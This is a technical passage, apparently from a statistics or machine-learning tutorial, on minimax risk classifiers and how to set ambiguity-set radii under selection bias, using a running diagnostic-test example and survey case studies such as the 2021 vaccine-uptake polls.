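In the example, with the cells in the same order as in the table, the best weights are $\mu^*=(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,0,0)$. With a positive test the scores are $\tfrac12$ for "ill" and $-\tfrac12$ for "healthy", and with a negative test both are zero. This gives $\varphi(\mu^*)=-\tfrac12$, and the objective is

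$$1-0.16-0.5+0.054=0.394,$$

as before. Subtracting $\varphi$ from the scores gives probabilities of 1 and 0 after a positive test and $\tfrac12$ each after a negative one, which is the coin rule.

The minimization runs over all rules, not only linear ones. The scores are linear in the features because of the moment constraints, so choosing the moments also determines the form of the classifier. Unusually, the method minimizes the 0-1 loss itself. In ordinary training, minimizing this loss is computationally intractable in general, so standard methods use a smoother substitute. Farnia and Tse point out that allowing randomized rules is an important part of why the minimax version is tractable.

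### Why a poorly known moment loses its influence

The term $\lambda\cdot|\mu|$ is the sum of $\lambda_i|\mu_i|$ over all moments. A penalty on absolute values like this is called an L1 penalty, and it tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Most methods use one penalty strength for all features and tune it by cross-validation, testing on held-out parts of the sample. Here each feature has its own strength, equal to the radius of its moment.

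$\mu^*$ is zero on the two cells for negative tests, which have by far the largest radii, 0.28 and 0.18. Suppose we instead put weight $-t$ on the ill and $t$ on the healthy in these cells, for some $t$ up to $\tfrac12$. The value of $\varphi$ stays at $-\tfrac12$. The fit to the centre improves the objective by $(0.50-0.10)\,t=0.40t$, but the penalty adds $(0.28+0.18)\,t=0.46t$. The sample suggests that people with a negative test are mostly healthy, but given the analyst's radii, this evidence is too weak to act on.

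Such a feature would get some weight in a large enough sample if the radii allowed only for sampling noise, but when they also allow for selection, its weight can stay at zero however many cases the analyst collects. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would favor the feature based on how well it predicts under $P$.

This penalty also does not depend on the units of each feature. In the minimax program, recording age in months instead of years multiplies the moment and its radius by twelve and divides the weight by twelve, so the penalty stays the same. Analysts using an ordinary L1 penalty usually standardize the features first because the units affect the result.

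### Randomized and deterministic versions

Many users won't accept randomized predictions. The deterministic version of the MRC always picks the label with the highest score. Its error is at most twice that of the randomized rule, in any population. When the deterministic rule is wrong about a case, some other label scored at least as high as the true one, so the randomized rule gives the true label a probability of at most one half and is wrong about that case at least half of the time.

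A factor of two is a weak guarantee if the randomized rule has a worst-case risk of 39.4%. In the example, the scores for a negative test are tied, so the theory allows either label. Choosing "healthy" gives a worst-case risk of 42.4%, while choosing "ill" gives 72.4%. An analyst who wants a deterministic rule should therefore compute that rule's worst-case risk by holding $h$ fixed and minimizing the bound over $\mu$, which is only the first step of the derivation. When the probabilities are close to even, it may be wiser to order another test than to assign a label.

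On ordinary data, the deterministic version often does better. Mazuelas and colleagues compared the two versions on ten standard datasets, split at random into training and test cases. The deterministic version had lower test error on nine and tied on the tenth, though its performance bounds were looser. The largest gap was on a set of chemical compounds, where its error was 12% and the other version's was 18%.

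### Logarithmic loss and maximum entropy

An analyst who needs probabilities rather than labels can use the logarithmic loss, $-\log h(y\mid x)$, which is large when the rule gives the true label a low probability. The same two steps apply. The rule must now satisfy $h(y\mid x)\ge e^{\mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)-\nu}$, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the training problem becomes

$$\min_\mu\ -\tau\cdot\mu+\max_x\,\log\sum_y e^{\mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)}+\lambda\cdot|\mu|.$$

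If the set also fixes the input distribution to that of the training sample, as in Farnia and Tse's method, an average over the training inputs replaces the maximum over $x$. With sample averages as the centre, the objective is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n-\log\frac{e^{\mu\cdot\Phi(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_y e^{\mu\cdot\Phi(x_i,y)}}+\lambda\cdot|\mu|,$$

which is logistic regression with an L1 penalty, one of the most widely used methods in statistics. So anyone who fits such a model is already protecting it against a set of distributions of this kind.

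Farnia and Tse explain the link to entropy by letting the adversary move first. If the population $D$ were known, the best rule would output $D$'s own label probabilities, and its expected loss would be the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the input is known. The adversary therefore picks the population with the highest conditional entropy that the constraints allow, and the best rule outputs that population's label probabilities.

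In the example, this is the population with cells 0.256, 0.044, 0.35 and 0.35. The rule assigns an 85% chance of illness after a positive test, compared with 100% under the 0-1 version, and a 50% chance after a negative one.

For the 0-1 loss, knowing the worst population isn't enough to find the rule. In that population, "predict $x$", the coin rule and calling everyone ill all have an error of 39.4%, but their worst-case risks range from 39.4% to 72.4%. Solving for $\mu$ avoids this problem because the weights directly give a rule that limits the error for every population in the set.

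With the 0-1 loss and fixed inputs, training again minimizes an average loss over the examples. For two labels coded as $-1$ and $1$, let $z$ be the label times a linear score, so that $z$ is positive when the score has the right sign. The loss on each example is $\max\{0,\ (1-z)/2,\ -z\}$, which Farnia and Tse call the minimax hinge loss. The support vector machine uses a similar function, $\max\{0,\,1-z\}$, as a substitute for the 0-1 loss.

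### Known means and covariances

When the constraints are on means and covariances, the adversary's best choice of distribution has a closed form. Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used it in *Minimax Probability Machine* to build a linear classifier for two classes. Let the ill have mean $m_1$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_1$, and the healthy $m_0$ and $\Sigma_0$. The classifier labels a person ill if $a\cdot x\ge b$, where the analyst chooses the direction $a$ and the threshold $b$.

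For the healthy, the distance from the mean to the boundary in standard deviations is

$$d=\frac{b-a\cdot m_0}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_0a}}.$$

Among all distributions with this mean and covariance, the largest possible probability of landing on the wrong side is $1/(1+d^2)$. The same formula holds for the ill, with the distance measured from the other side. To make the worse of the two errors as small as possible, the boundary should be equally far from both means, at some distance $\kappa$ that is as large as possible. Adding the two distance conditions eliminates $b$ and gives

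$$a\cdot(m_1-m_0)\ \ge\ \kappa\Big(\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_1a}+\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_0a}\Big).$$

Rescaling $a$ doesn't change the classifier, so we can set the left-hand side to 1. Training then means solving

$$\min_a\ \sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_1a}+\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_0a}\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\cdot(m_1-m_0)=1.$$

The largest $\kappa$ is 1 divided by this minimum, and the worst-case error is $1/(1+\kappa^2)$. Each square root is the length of a vector that depends linearly on $a$, so the minimization is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle well. Lanckriet and colleagues say that solving it takes about as much computation as training a support vector machine.

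With a single blood value as the only feature, the problem can be solved without a solver. Suppose healthy people have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and ill people have a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 10. Then $\kappa=30/(5+10)=2$, the threshold is 110, and the worst-case error is 20% in each class. If both classes were normally distributed, the error at the same threshold would be about 2.3%. The error among the healthy reaches 20% only if a fifth of them have a value of exactly 110 and all the others have 97.5.

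The bound is often this loose on real data. Lanckriet and colleagues tested the linear version on random splits of standard datasets. On the breast cancer dataset, the guaranteed accuracy was 84.4% and the actual accuracy was 97.2%. On the Pima diabetes dataset, the guarantee was only 31.2%, worse than random guessing, and the actual accuracy was 73.8%. The classifier was about as accurate as a support vector machine. The paper also shows that assuming normal distributions gives the same boundary and changes only the predicted accuracy, so here too an unrealistic worst case can produce a reasonable decision.

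This program treats the means and covariances as exact, which is a serious limitation when they come from a skewed sample. The longer journal version, *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002), allows for estimation errors through a simple change to the program's inputs. The analyst still has to specify how large those errors may be.

### Computing the solution

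For a box set with the 0-1 loss, the training problem is a linear program, which minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. The conversion splits each weight into a positive and a negative part, so that the absolute value becomes their sum, and adds a variable that must be at least as large as every expression inside $\varphi$. This requires one constraint for each combination of an input and a non-empty group of labels. The running example has two inputs and three groups, so it needs six constraints. A dataset with 70,000 images and ten classes needs about 72 million.

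The maximum in $\varphi$ is over all possible inputs, which are infinite in number when features are continuous. Mazuelas and colleagues replace them with a finite sample of inputs, and show that the resulting error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of inputs. In most of their experiments they use the training inputs, but their proof assumes that the inputs come from the target distribution, and a skewed sample breaks this assumption. If some kinds of people never appear in the sample, the computed worst-case risk doesn't cover populations that contain them. To cover them, the analyst can add unlabelled inputs from the full population, or a list of inputs that seem possible. Using a finite set of inputs is a milder restriction than fixing the input distribution, because the adversary can still change how common each input is.

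A finite list of inputs can also leave the set empty, especially if the centre comes from a source other than the sample. Mazuelas and colleagues give another linear program that widens the radii and shifts the centre just enough to prevent this.

For large problems, a subgradient method can replace the full linear program. Each step finds the input and label group that currently determine $\varphi$, then moves the weights in a direction based on that one constraint. The method can't look at only a few random examples per step, as is usual, because its objective contains a maximum over inputs where ordinary training has an average. Mazuelas and colleagues cut the time per step by more than 90% by updating only what changes when a weight switches sign.

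Constraint generation solves a small version of the linear program and extends it as needed. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2023) apply it in *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions* to problems with many features, such as gene measurements from fewer than a hundred patients. The algorithm starts with a few moments and finds the worst population they allow. It then checks this population against the moments it left out, adds those the population violates most, and drops those it satisfies by a margin. The worst-case risk never rises between rounds. With up to 100 new features per round, the method was on average ten times faster than solving the full program.

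Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, extended the idea to large samples and many classes by adding constraints gradually as well. They also search the label groups quickly by sorting the labels by score, since the worst group of a given size for a given input always consists of the labels with the highest scores. The table gives some of their training times in seconds, with a dash where they list none.

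| Dataset | Examples | Classes | Full linear program | Subgradient method | Constraint generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar (star signals) | 17,898 | 2 | 70 | 250 | 7.2 |
| RCV1 (news texts) | 20,242 | 2 | 21,000 | 36,000 | 8,100 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 70,000 | 10 | – | 180,000 | 2,500 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 60,000 | 100 | – | – | 97,000 |

They summarize the speedup as about tenfold for large samples, twofold when there are also many features, and a hundredfold with many classes, but the largest speedup in their listed times is closer to seventyfold, on MNIST. Even the new method took more than a day on CIFAR-100. On RCV1, which has 47,236 features, a comparable algorithm for support vector machines took only 250 seconds.

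If the solver stops early with moments left out, it overestimates the worst-case risk, which is a safe error. If constraints are left out, the reported risk is too low by at most the largest remaining violation. The 2025 experiments tolerated violations of up to one percentage point, but the measured errors were at most 0.2 points. The subgradient method was off by about 6 points on RCV1. Quoting the worst-case risk as a guarantee therefore requires checking the solver's tolerance first.

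*MRCpy* (Bondugula, Álvarez and colleagues, 2021) describes a free Python library of the same name that implements these classifiers. The library follows the conventions of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, so users can train a model with `fit` and apply it with `predict`. The class `MRC` uses the box set and reports upper and lower bounds on the expected loss. The class `CMRC` also fixes the input distribution and gives no such bounds. Both accept the 0-1 or the logarithmic loss, and users can supply their own feature mapping. Users can also choose between a fast accelerated subgradient solver and a slower, more accurate one. The library now includes the constraint-generation methods too.

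Mazuelas et al. and Bondugula et al. set the radii in their experiments in proportion to the sample standard deviations of the features, so an analyst with a skewed sample has to supply different radii.

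## Choosing the radius

A sample average $\tau$ can differ from the target moment because the sample is finite and because it comes from $P$ instead of $Q$. The triangle inequality separates these errors:

$$|\tau-\mathbb E_Q[\Phi]|\ \le\ \underbrace{|\tau-\mathbb E_P[\Phi]|}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{|\mathbb E_P[\Phi]-\mathbb E_Q[\Phi]|}_{\text{selection bias}}.$$

An analyst who can bound both the sampling error and the selection bias can use the sum of the two bounds as the radius. Probability theory gives a bound on the sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. A bound on the selection bias has to come from knowledge of how people entered the sample.

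### Sampling error

Mazuelas and colleagues prove a limit on sampling error that holds for all moments at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $K$ scalar features whose values lie between $-C$ and $C$, it is

$$\lambda=C\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2K|\mathcal Y|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of labels. The running example has two scalar features, two labels and $C=1$. At $\delta=0.05$ the logarithm is that of 160, and the radius is 0.101 for 1,000 cases and 0.010 for 100,000.

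The formula gives a larger radius than necessary for features that are always 0 or 1, because it allows for values down to $-1$. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to such features halves the radius, to 0.050 and 0.005.

A second formula from the same theorem uses the sample variance $v_i$ of each moment's feature:

$$\lambda_i=2C\sqrt{\frac{2v_i\log(4K|\mathcal Y|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{14\,C\log(4K|\mathcal Y|/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

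This helps with rare combinations, whose variance is small. For healthy people with a positive test, who make up 4% of the sample, it gives a radius of 0.0045 at 100,000 cases, less than half of what the first formula gives. In small samples, however, the last term is large. At 1,000 cases, the radius for ill people with a positive test is 0.130, while the first formula gives 0.101.

Both formulas assume that the analyst chose the features before seeing the sample. If an algorithm picked them using the sample, for example by searching for the most useful age threshold, a third version of the theorem applies, which depends on how rich the family of candidate features was.

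### Three limits on selection bias

Suppose the analyst knows only the sampled share $f$. Since $Q=fP+(1-f)R$, where $R$ is the distribution of the missing people,

$$\mathbb E_P[\Phi]-\mathbb E_Q[\Phi]=(1-f)\big(\mathbb E_P[\Phi]-\mathbb E_R[\Phi]\big).$$

Two averages of the same feature can't differ by more than the feature's range, so the bias is at most $(1-f)$ times the range. In the example, this bound is 0.4 for every cell.

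A radius of 0.4 around the sample average is larger than necessary, though. Ill people with a negative test make up 10% of $P$, so their share of the full population must be between $0.6\times0.10=0.06$ and $0.06+0.4=0.46$. Moving the centre to the middle of that interval halves the radius to 0.2 without excluding any possible population. Using the midpoints as the centre changes the minimax rule from a coin flip for everybody to "predict $x$".

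A tighter limit needs some idea of how strongly selection depends on the feature. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact identity for this. Let $s$ be 1 for members of the sampled subpopulation and 0 for everyone else, and let $\phi$ be one component of $\Phi$. The average of $\phi$ among the sampled is $\mathbb E_Q[s\phi]/f$. Subtracting the population average gives

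$$\mathbb E_P[\phi]-\mathbb E_Q[\phi]=\frac{\mathbb E_Q[s\phi]-f\,\mathbb E_Q[\phi]}{f}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_Q(s,\phi)}{f}.$$

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $s$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

$$\mathbb E_P[\phi]-\mathbb E_Q[\phi]=\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation in the population, and $\rho$ is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the population between being sampled and the feature's value. The identity holds for any selection mechanism. If the analyst can justify an upper bound on $|\rho|$, substituting it into the right-hand side gives a radius.

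The remaining limit uses the selection bound $\Gamma$ from Sahoo and colleagues, in the form where a case's chance of being sampled, divided by the average chance, lies between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$. That ratio equals the ratio of the case's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. To move a moment as far as possible within these limits, an adversary takes a fraction $1/(\Gamma+1)$ of the cases in $P$, multiplies their weight by $\Gamma$, and divides the weight of all the others by $\Gamma$. The weights still average 1, and the total probability that changes hands is

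$$\frac{1}{\Gamma+1}(\Gamma-1)=\frac{\Gamma-1}{\Gamma+1}.$$

The moment therefore changes by at most the feature's range times this fraction. For $Q_A$, the smallest valid $\Gamma$ is 1.6, because two of the cells are 1.6 times as common in the population as in the sample. This gives a limit of 0.23. For $Q_B$, the smallest valid $\Gamma$ is 3.8 and the limit is 0.58, which is worse than the limit from knowing $f$ alone.

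For rare features, $\Gamma$ is much more useful than this suggests. A cell with share $p$ under $P$ has a share of at most $\Gamma p$ in the population. With $\Gamma=1.6$, the share of people who are ill with a negative test can therefore rise from 10% to at most 16%, which is their share in $Q_A$. If several limits are defensible, the analyst can apply all of them and keep the narrowest range for each moment.

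The main model of Sahoo and colleagues limits selection only among people with the same inputs. They expect this version to need a smaller $\Gamma$ because it doesn't have to account for selection on the inputs, but in $Q_A$ it needs 1.88. A value of $\Gamma$ elicited for one version shouldn't be used in the formula for the other.

### The example with a limit on ρ

Suppose the analyst believes that $|\rho|$ is at most 0.25 for every cell. With $f=0.6$, the factor $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ is 0.816. The table compares the resulting radii with the actual bias. These radii exclude sampling error, which would add 0.010 to each at 100,000 cases.

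| Cell | Bias if $Q=Q_A$ | Bias if $Q=Q_B$ | Radius, $\sigma$ from $Q_A$ | Radius, $\sigma$ from the sample | Possible share, $\sigma$ unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1,\ y=1$ | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.098 | 0.269 to 0.462 |
| $x=1,\ y=0$ | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.015 to 0.102 |
| $x=0,\ y=1$ | 0.060 | 0.280 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.054 to 0.178 |
| $x=0,\ y=0$ | 0 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.400 to 0.600 |

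The radii in the fourth column are large enough to cover $Q_A$, where the largest correlation is 0.23, but too small to cover $Q_B$ in three of the four cells. The shortfall is worst for ill people with a negative test, where $|\rho|$ is about 0.71 and the bias is nearly four times the radius.

In practice $\sigma$ is unknown too, since it is the standard deviation over the full population. The safest substitute is half the feature's range, because no feature can have a larger standard deviation. For a yes-or-no feature this is $\tfrac12$, which gives a radius of 0.102 for every cell. This increases the radius only slightly for common features but doubles it for healthy people with a positive test. For a feature like age among the ill, half the range is a very loose limit, and a standard deviation from a trustworthy survey would be better.

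The sample's standard deviation can be too small, because the selection that distorts the average also distorts the spread. In $Q_A$ it happens to be large enough, at 0.061 against a bias of 0.060. In $Q_B$ it is 0.30 for ill people with a negative test, but the true value is 0.49.

For yes-or-no features there is no need to guess. If $p$ is the share under $P$ and $q$ the unknown share in the population, then $\sigma^2=q(1-q)$, and the limit on $\rho$ becomes

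$$(p-q)^2\le c\,q(1-q),\qquad c=\rho^2\,\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

This is a quadratic inequality in $q$. Its solutions lie between

$$\frac{2p+c\pm\sqrt{c^2+4c\,p(1-p)}}{2(1+c)},$$

which gives the last column of the table. The ranges are lopsided for rare cells, so the analyst should again use their midpoints as the centre.

### Where a limit on ρ or Γ can come from

Everyone in the sample has $s=1$, so the sample contains no direct information about $\rho$. Meng points out that this is unavoidable, because if we could learn $\rho$ from the sample, we could use the identity to find the bias as well. But when the true value becomes known later, as it does after an election, we can solve the identity for $\rho$ and use it to plan the next study.

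For the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation $\rho$ of about −0.005 between answering a large survey and intending to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, a poll of 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

The 2021 vaccine surveys are a second case where the true figure is known, because official records showed how many people had received a dose. By May 2021, the Census Household Pulse survey overestimated uptake among American adults by 14 percentage points, and a survey run through Facebook overestimated it by 17. The much smaller Axios-Ipsos survey was off by 5, according to *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding in Internet-Based Epidemiology*. The original analysis, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) by Valerie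 Bradley and colleagues, measures data quality with Meng's correlation.

An analyst can't simply copy a $\rho$ from such a survey, because the resulting radius may be far too small. Suppose a survey reaches one adult in a thousand and reports 67% when the true figure is 50%. The factor $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ is about 32, so $\rho$ is only 0.011. In the running example, where $f=0.6$, that $\rho$ gives a radius of 0.004 for a feature that half the population has, even though the same mechanism produced an error of 0.17 in the survey.

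*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports a median error of 16 points for the CVoter survey in India, even though the median $\rho$ was only 0.0005. Meng also shows that $f$ limits how large $\rho$ can be. When $f$ is 1% and half the population has the feature, $|\rho|$ can't exceed 0.1005, even if selection depends only on that feature.

The gap in response rates travels better. Let $\Delta$ be the chance of being sampled among people who have a yes-or-no feature, minus the chance among those who don't. Meng's formula for $\rho$ in terms of $\Delta$ turns the identity into

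$$\mathbb E_P[\phi]-\mathbb E_Q[\phi]=\frac{\Delta}{f}\,q(1-q).$$

The ratio $\Delta/f$ of the gap to the average response rate stays the same if everyone's response rate is ten times higher. In the survey that was 17 points too high, the ratio is $0.17/0.25=0.68$. In the running example, a ratio of 0.68 allows a bias of 0.091 for a cell with a true share of 16%, and of 0.16 for one with a true share of 38%. Selection this strong would therefore account for the bias on ill people with a negative test in $Q_A$ (0.060) but not in $Q_B$ (0.280).

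Even a correctly converted figure describes only one survey at one time. In the Indian comparison, selection into the Facebook survey was more biased in the United States than in India. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects to judging the Facebook survey by its state-level estimates for late March 2021, when many adults could not yet get a vaccine. The survey's agreement with official state figures became much stronger in the following weeks. An analyst with several past comparisons should look at the worst of them as well as the average.

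Selection on observed variables gives another benchmark. In the vaccine data, people without a college education were underrepresented by at least twenty points, so $\Delta/f$ for education was at least 0.8 in absolute value. In a survey where the ratio for vaccination was 0.68, an analyst who assumed that selection on vaccination was no stronger than selection on education would have been right.

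The running example shows how this can fail. The only visible input is the test result, and its correlation with being sampled is 0.16 in $Q_A$ and 0.27 in $Q_B$. The largest hidden correlations, those for combinations of test result and illness, are 0.23 in $Q_A$ and 0.71 in $Q_B$. Multiplying the visible correlation by 1.5 is enough for $Q_A$, but a factor of more than 2.6 is necessary for $Q_B$, and the analyst cannot tell which factor applies.

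If the analyst first reweights the sample to correct what is visible, only the leftover selection counts. Household Pulse already weighted on race and education and was still more than ten points too high in late May, as Bradley and colleagues note. They suggest political partisanship and rural residence as possible reasons. Weights also have a price. In Meng's weighted version of the identity, the factor becomes

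$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f+\mathrm{CV}^2}{f}},$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. With $f=0.6$ and a CV of 1, the factor rises from 0.82 to 1.53, so the weights must cut the correlation almost in half just to break even.

Experts rarely have opinions about correlations, but they may know something about who gets recruited. If $\pi$ is the chance that a person in a given cell belongs to the sampled subpopulation, the cell's share of the population is exactly $q=fp/\pi$. Suppose a clinic's staff are confident that at least 30% of ill people with a negative test would be in the sampled subpopulation. This cell's share of the population is then at most $0.6\times0.10/0.30=0.20$, which covers $Q_A$. In $Q_B$ the true chance is 16%, so the staff's lower bound would be too high by a factor of about two. A question about $\pi$ is probably the easiest one to put to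 someone who knows the recruitment process, and it needs neither $\rho$ nor $\sigma$.

### Why cross-validation favours a small radius

Most machine-learning practitioners would choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, keeping the radius with the lowest error on held-out cases. Those cases also come from $P$, so this procedure does not measure how well a radius protects against other populations.

If the radii that just cover $Q_B$ are all multiplied by a common factor below 0.87, the minimax rule is "predict $x$". Above 0.87, the rule flips a coin for people with a negative test. In a large held-out set, the first rule is wrong 14% of the time and the second 34%, so cross-validation will never choose a radius that covers $Q_B$, even though the coin rule's error rate under $Q_B$ is three percentage points lower.

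Cross-validation can still find a sensible allowance for sampling error, since overfitting shows up on held-out cases, but it can't help set the allowance for selection.

The analyst can also apply importance weights to the held-out cases, but the weights correct only for covariate shift, and $Q_B$ involves more than that. With weights based on the test result, "predict $x$" has an error of 14.7% and the coin rule has an error of 38.0%, so the analyst would still wrongly choose "predict $x$".

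Even under true covariate shift, a few large weights can spoil the comparison. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias*, use the fact that the weights must average 1. When the weights in a particular sample average more than that, the error estimate is usually off in a predictable direction, so they subtract a multiple of the excess:

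$$\frac1n\sum_i\big[\ell_i w_i-\beta(w_i-1)\big],$$

with $\beta$ estimated by regressing the weighted losses $\ell_iw_i$ on the weights. They tested this on simulated data, choosing the strength of a penalty for a linear classifier over 100,000 repetitions. On average the correction made almost no difference. In the tenth of the datasets with the most variable weights, ordinary weighted validation chose much worse penalties and the corrected version did not.

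Holding out whole groups is more informative than holding out random cases. If the sample comes from ten hospitals, the analyst can compare each hospital's moments with those of the other nine. The largest difference $d$ is a rough guess at how far the missing people's moments might be from those of the sampled people, and the corresponding radius is $(1-f)d$. With $d=0.25$ and $f=0.6$, the radius is 0.10, which is large enough to include $Q_A$.

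In $Q_B$, however, the share who are ill but test negative differs by 0.70 between the missing people and the sampled ones. If everyone in the data went to a hospital willingly, comparing hospitals won't show what people who avoid hospitals are like. Small groups cause the opposite error, because their moments differ by chance and make $d$ too large.

### One radius for training, another for the bound

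The analyst doesn't have to use the same radius to train the classifier and to judge it.

For sampling error, Mazuelas and colleagues distinguish between a radius that holds with 95% confidence for any distribution and the actual error in the sample, which is usually much smaller. Training with the larger radius makes the classifier needlessly cautious. In most of their experiments they use $\lambda=0.3\sqrt{v/n}$. With 1,000 cases, this gives a radius of 0.0046 for ill people with a positive test, about one twentieth of the 0.101 from their first formula.

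This choice of radius was tested on two datasets large enough to treat as the whole population, by drawing 1,000 training cases fifty times. The resulting classifiers had about the same error as classifiers whose radius was set to the true sampling error, which an analyst would not know in practice. Radii smaller than the true sampling error sometimes gave more accurate classifiers, but the smallest valid bound came from using the true sampling error.

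To get a valid bound for a classifier trained with a small radius $\lambda$, the analyst picks a larger radius $\lambda'$ that is believed to cover the target. The true risk is then at most

$$\overline R+(\lambda'-\lambda)\cdot|\mu^*|,$$

where $\overline R$ is the worst-case risk from training and $\mu^*$ contains the trained weights. If one radius was too small by 0.05 and its moment has a weight of $\tfrac12$, the correction is 2.5 percentage points. Holding the classifier fixed and solving for its worst-case risk over the larger set takes more computation but gives a bound at least as tight.

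Small training radii are harder to justify under selection bias. Random errors in different moments partly cancel and are usually well below their 95% limits, whereas selection shifts the moments in a consistent direction. Training with a radius near zero is harmless if the target is $Q_A$, because "predict $x$" is the best rule anyway, but it makes the classifier three percentage points worse if the target is $Q_B$.

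Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on which population the analyst thinks is more likely. The coin rule gives up 20 points of accuracy under $P$ to gain those three points, and many analysts would reasonably train with the small radius and use the large one only for the bound.

*Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and Honorio, 2023) proposes minimizing a mixture of worst-case and average loss, with weight $\beta_n$ on the worst case. Its theory requires $\beta_n$ to fall to zero faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This makes sense when the only problem is a finite sample, but under selection bias the protection would fade as the skewed sample grew.

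### Calibrated and learned radii

Several papers from 2026 fit the radius to data instead of setting it by hand. All of them use transport-based ambiguity sets, which contain the distributions reachable from a central one by moving probability a limited distance, so their radii don't translate directly into limits on moments. The methods also need data that an analyst with a skewed sample may not have.

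Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from a model that predicts a distribution for each outcome, then check where held-out outcomes fall within the predicted distributions. If too many land in the upper tail, for instance, the method shifts and stretches the ambiguity set in that direction, so the set can contain the true distribution with a smaller radius.

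The guarantee requires held-out cases with known outcomes, independent of the data used to train the model. It protects against selection only if those cases come from the target population. The theory also assumes a continuous numerical outcome, such as the size of a power outage, so it doesn't cover a label like "ill" or "healthy".

Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains a neural network to predict a suitable radius from current conditions. For a portfolio of 20 American shares, the predicted radius grows when markets are volatile. The network was trained to predict a radius that would contain 90% of forecast errors, but in the test period it contained only 76%, because training also rewarded small radii and good returns. Without the part of the objective that penalizes missed errors, the radius collapsed and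 contained none of them. Guo suggests a further adjustment on held-out data for users who need strict coverage. The network can learn from share prices observed every day, but a skewed health sample may not offer comparable data, because the health of people who never entered the study may stay unknown.

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, learn a separate radius for each group of cases. An inner problem trains the classifier with given radii, and an outer problem adjusts the radii to reduce the loss of whichever group does worst on a validation set. This avoids a grid search over many combinations of radii, but the validation set must record each case's group, and a group missing from it has no influence on the radii. The method chooses radii to produce a good classifier, without trying to cover the target distribution, so they belong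 on the training side of the distinction above.

An analyst who can obtain labelled cases from the target population can more simply use a random sample to set the centre and radius. In the running example, a random sample of 400 people from the full population would estimate all four cells to within 0.080 at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. A set centred on those estimates with radius 0.080 would cover the true distribution at the same confidence, whether it is $Q_A$ or $Q_B$, without any assumption about $\rho$ or $\Gamma$.

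## Using population statistics or unlabelled data to narrow the set

Few analysts can get a random labelled sample of the full population. More often they have a census table, a count of diagnosed patients or a file of records without labels. Each of these excludes some of the populations that the radii allow, though none determines $Q$.

### Adding a known total

Suppose the missing people look like group A, the analyst uses the radii that follow from $|\rho|\le0.25$, and laboratory records show that 34% of the full population tests positive.

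Without that last fact, healthy people with a positive test can make up at most $0.04+0.050=0.090$ of the population, and ill people with a negative test at most $0.10+0.075=0.175$. The rule "predict $x$" is wrong in exactly these two cases, so its worst-case risk is 26.5%.

The new constraint is $q_{11}+q_{10}=0.34$. The radius on ill people with a positive test keeps $q_{11}$ at or above $0.36-0.091=0.269$, so $q_{10}$ can be at most $0.34-0.269=0.071$. The constraint thus lowers the limit on healthy people with a positive test, even though the records don't show who is healthy. The limit on ill people with a negative test stays at 17.5%, well below the 66% of the population that tests negative. The worst-case risk falls to $0.071+0.175$, or 24.6%.

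In the training program, this fact is one more component of $\Phi$, the function $\mathbb I\{x=1\}$, with centre 0.34 and radius 0. Because the radius is 0, the program has no penalty for using this component. If the 34% comes from a survey, the radius should be the survey's margin of error. In this example, the fact no longer helps if the margin is above 1.9 percentage points, because $q_{10}$ could then reach 0.090 again. A random survey would need about 2,500 people to get a smaller margin than that at 95% confidence.

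A class total, such as the share of people who are ill, enters the same way, through the function $\mathbb I\{y=\text{ill}\}$. The table compares the two kinds of fact. For $Q_A$, it uses the radii based on $\rho$, and "predict $x$" is the best rule throughout. For $Q_B$, it uses the separate radii just large enough to include $Q_B$.

| What the analyst also knows | $Q_A$: worst case of "predict $x$" | $Q_B$: best rule | $Q_B$: worst case of that rule |
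|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.5% | Coin flip after a negative test | 39.4% |
| Share who test positive | 24.6% | Coin flip after a negative test | 39.4% |
| Share who are ill | 25.7% | Call everyone ill | 36.4% |
| Both shares | 23.8% | Call everyone ill | 36.4% |

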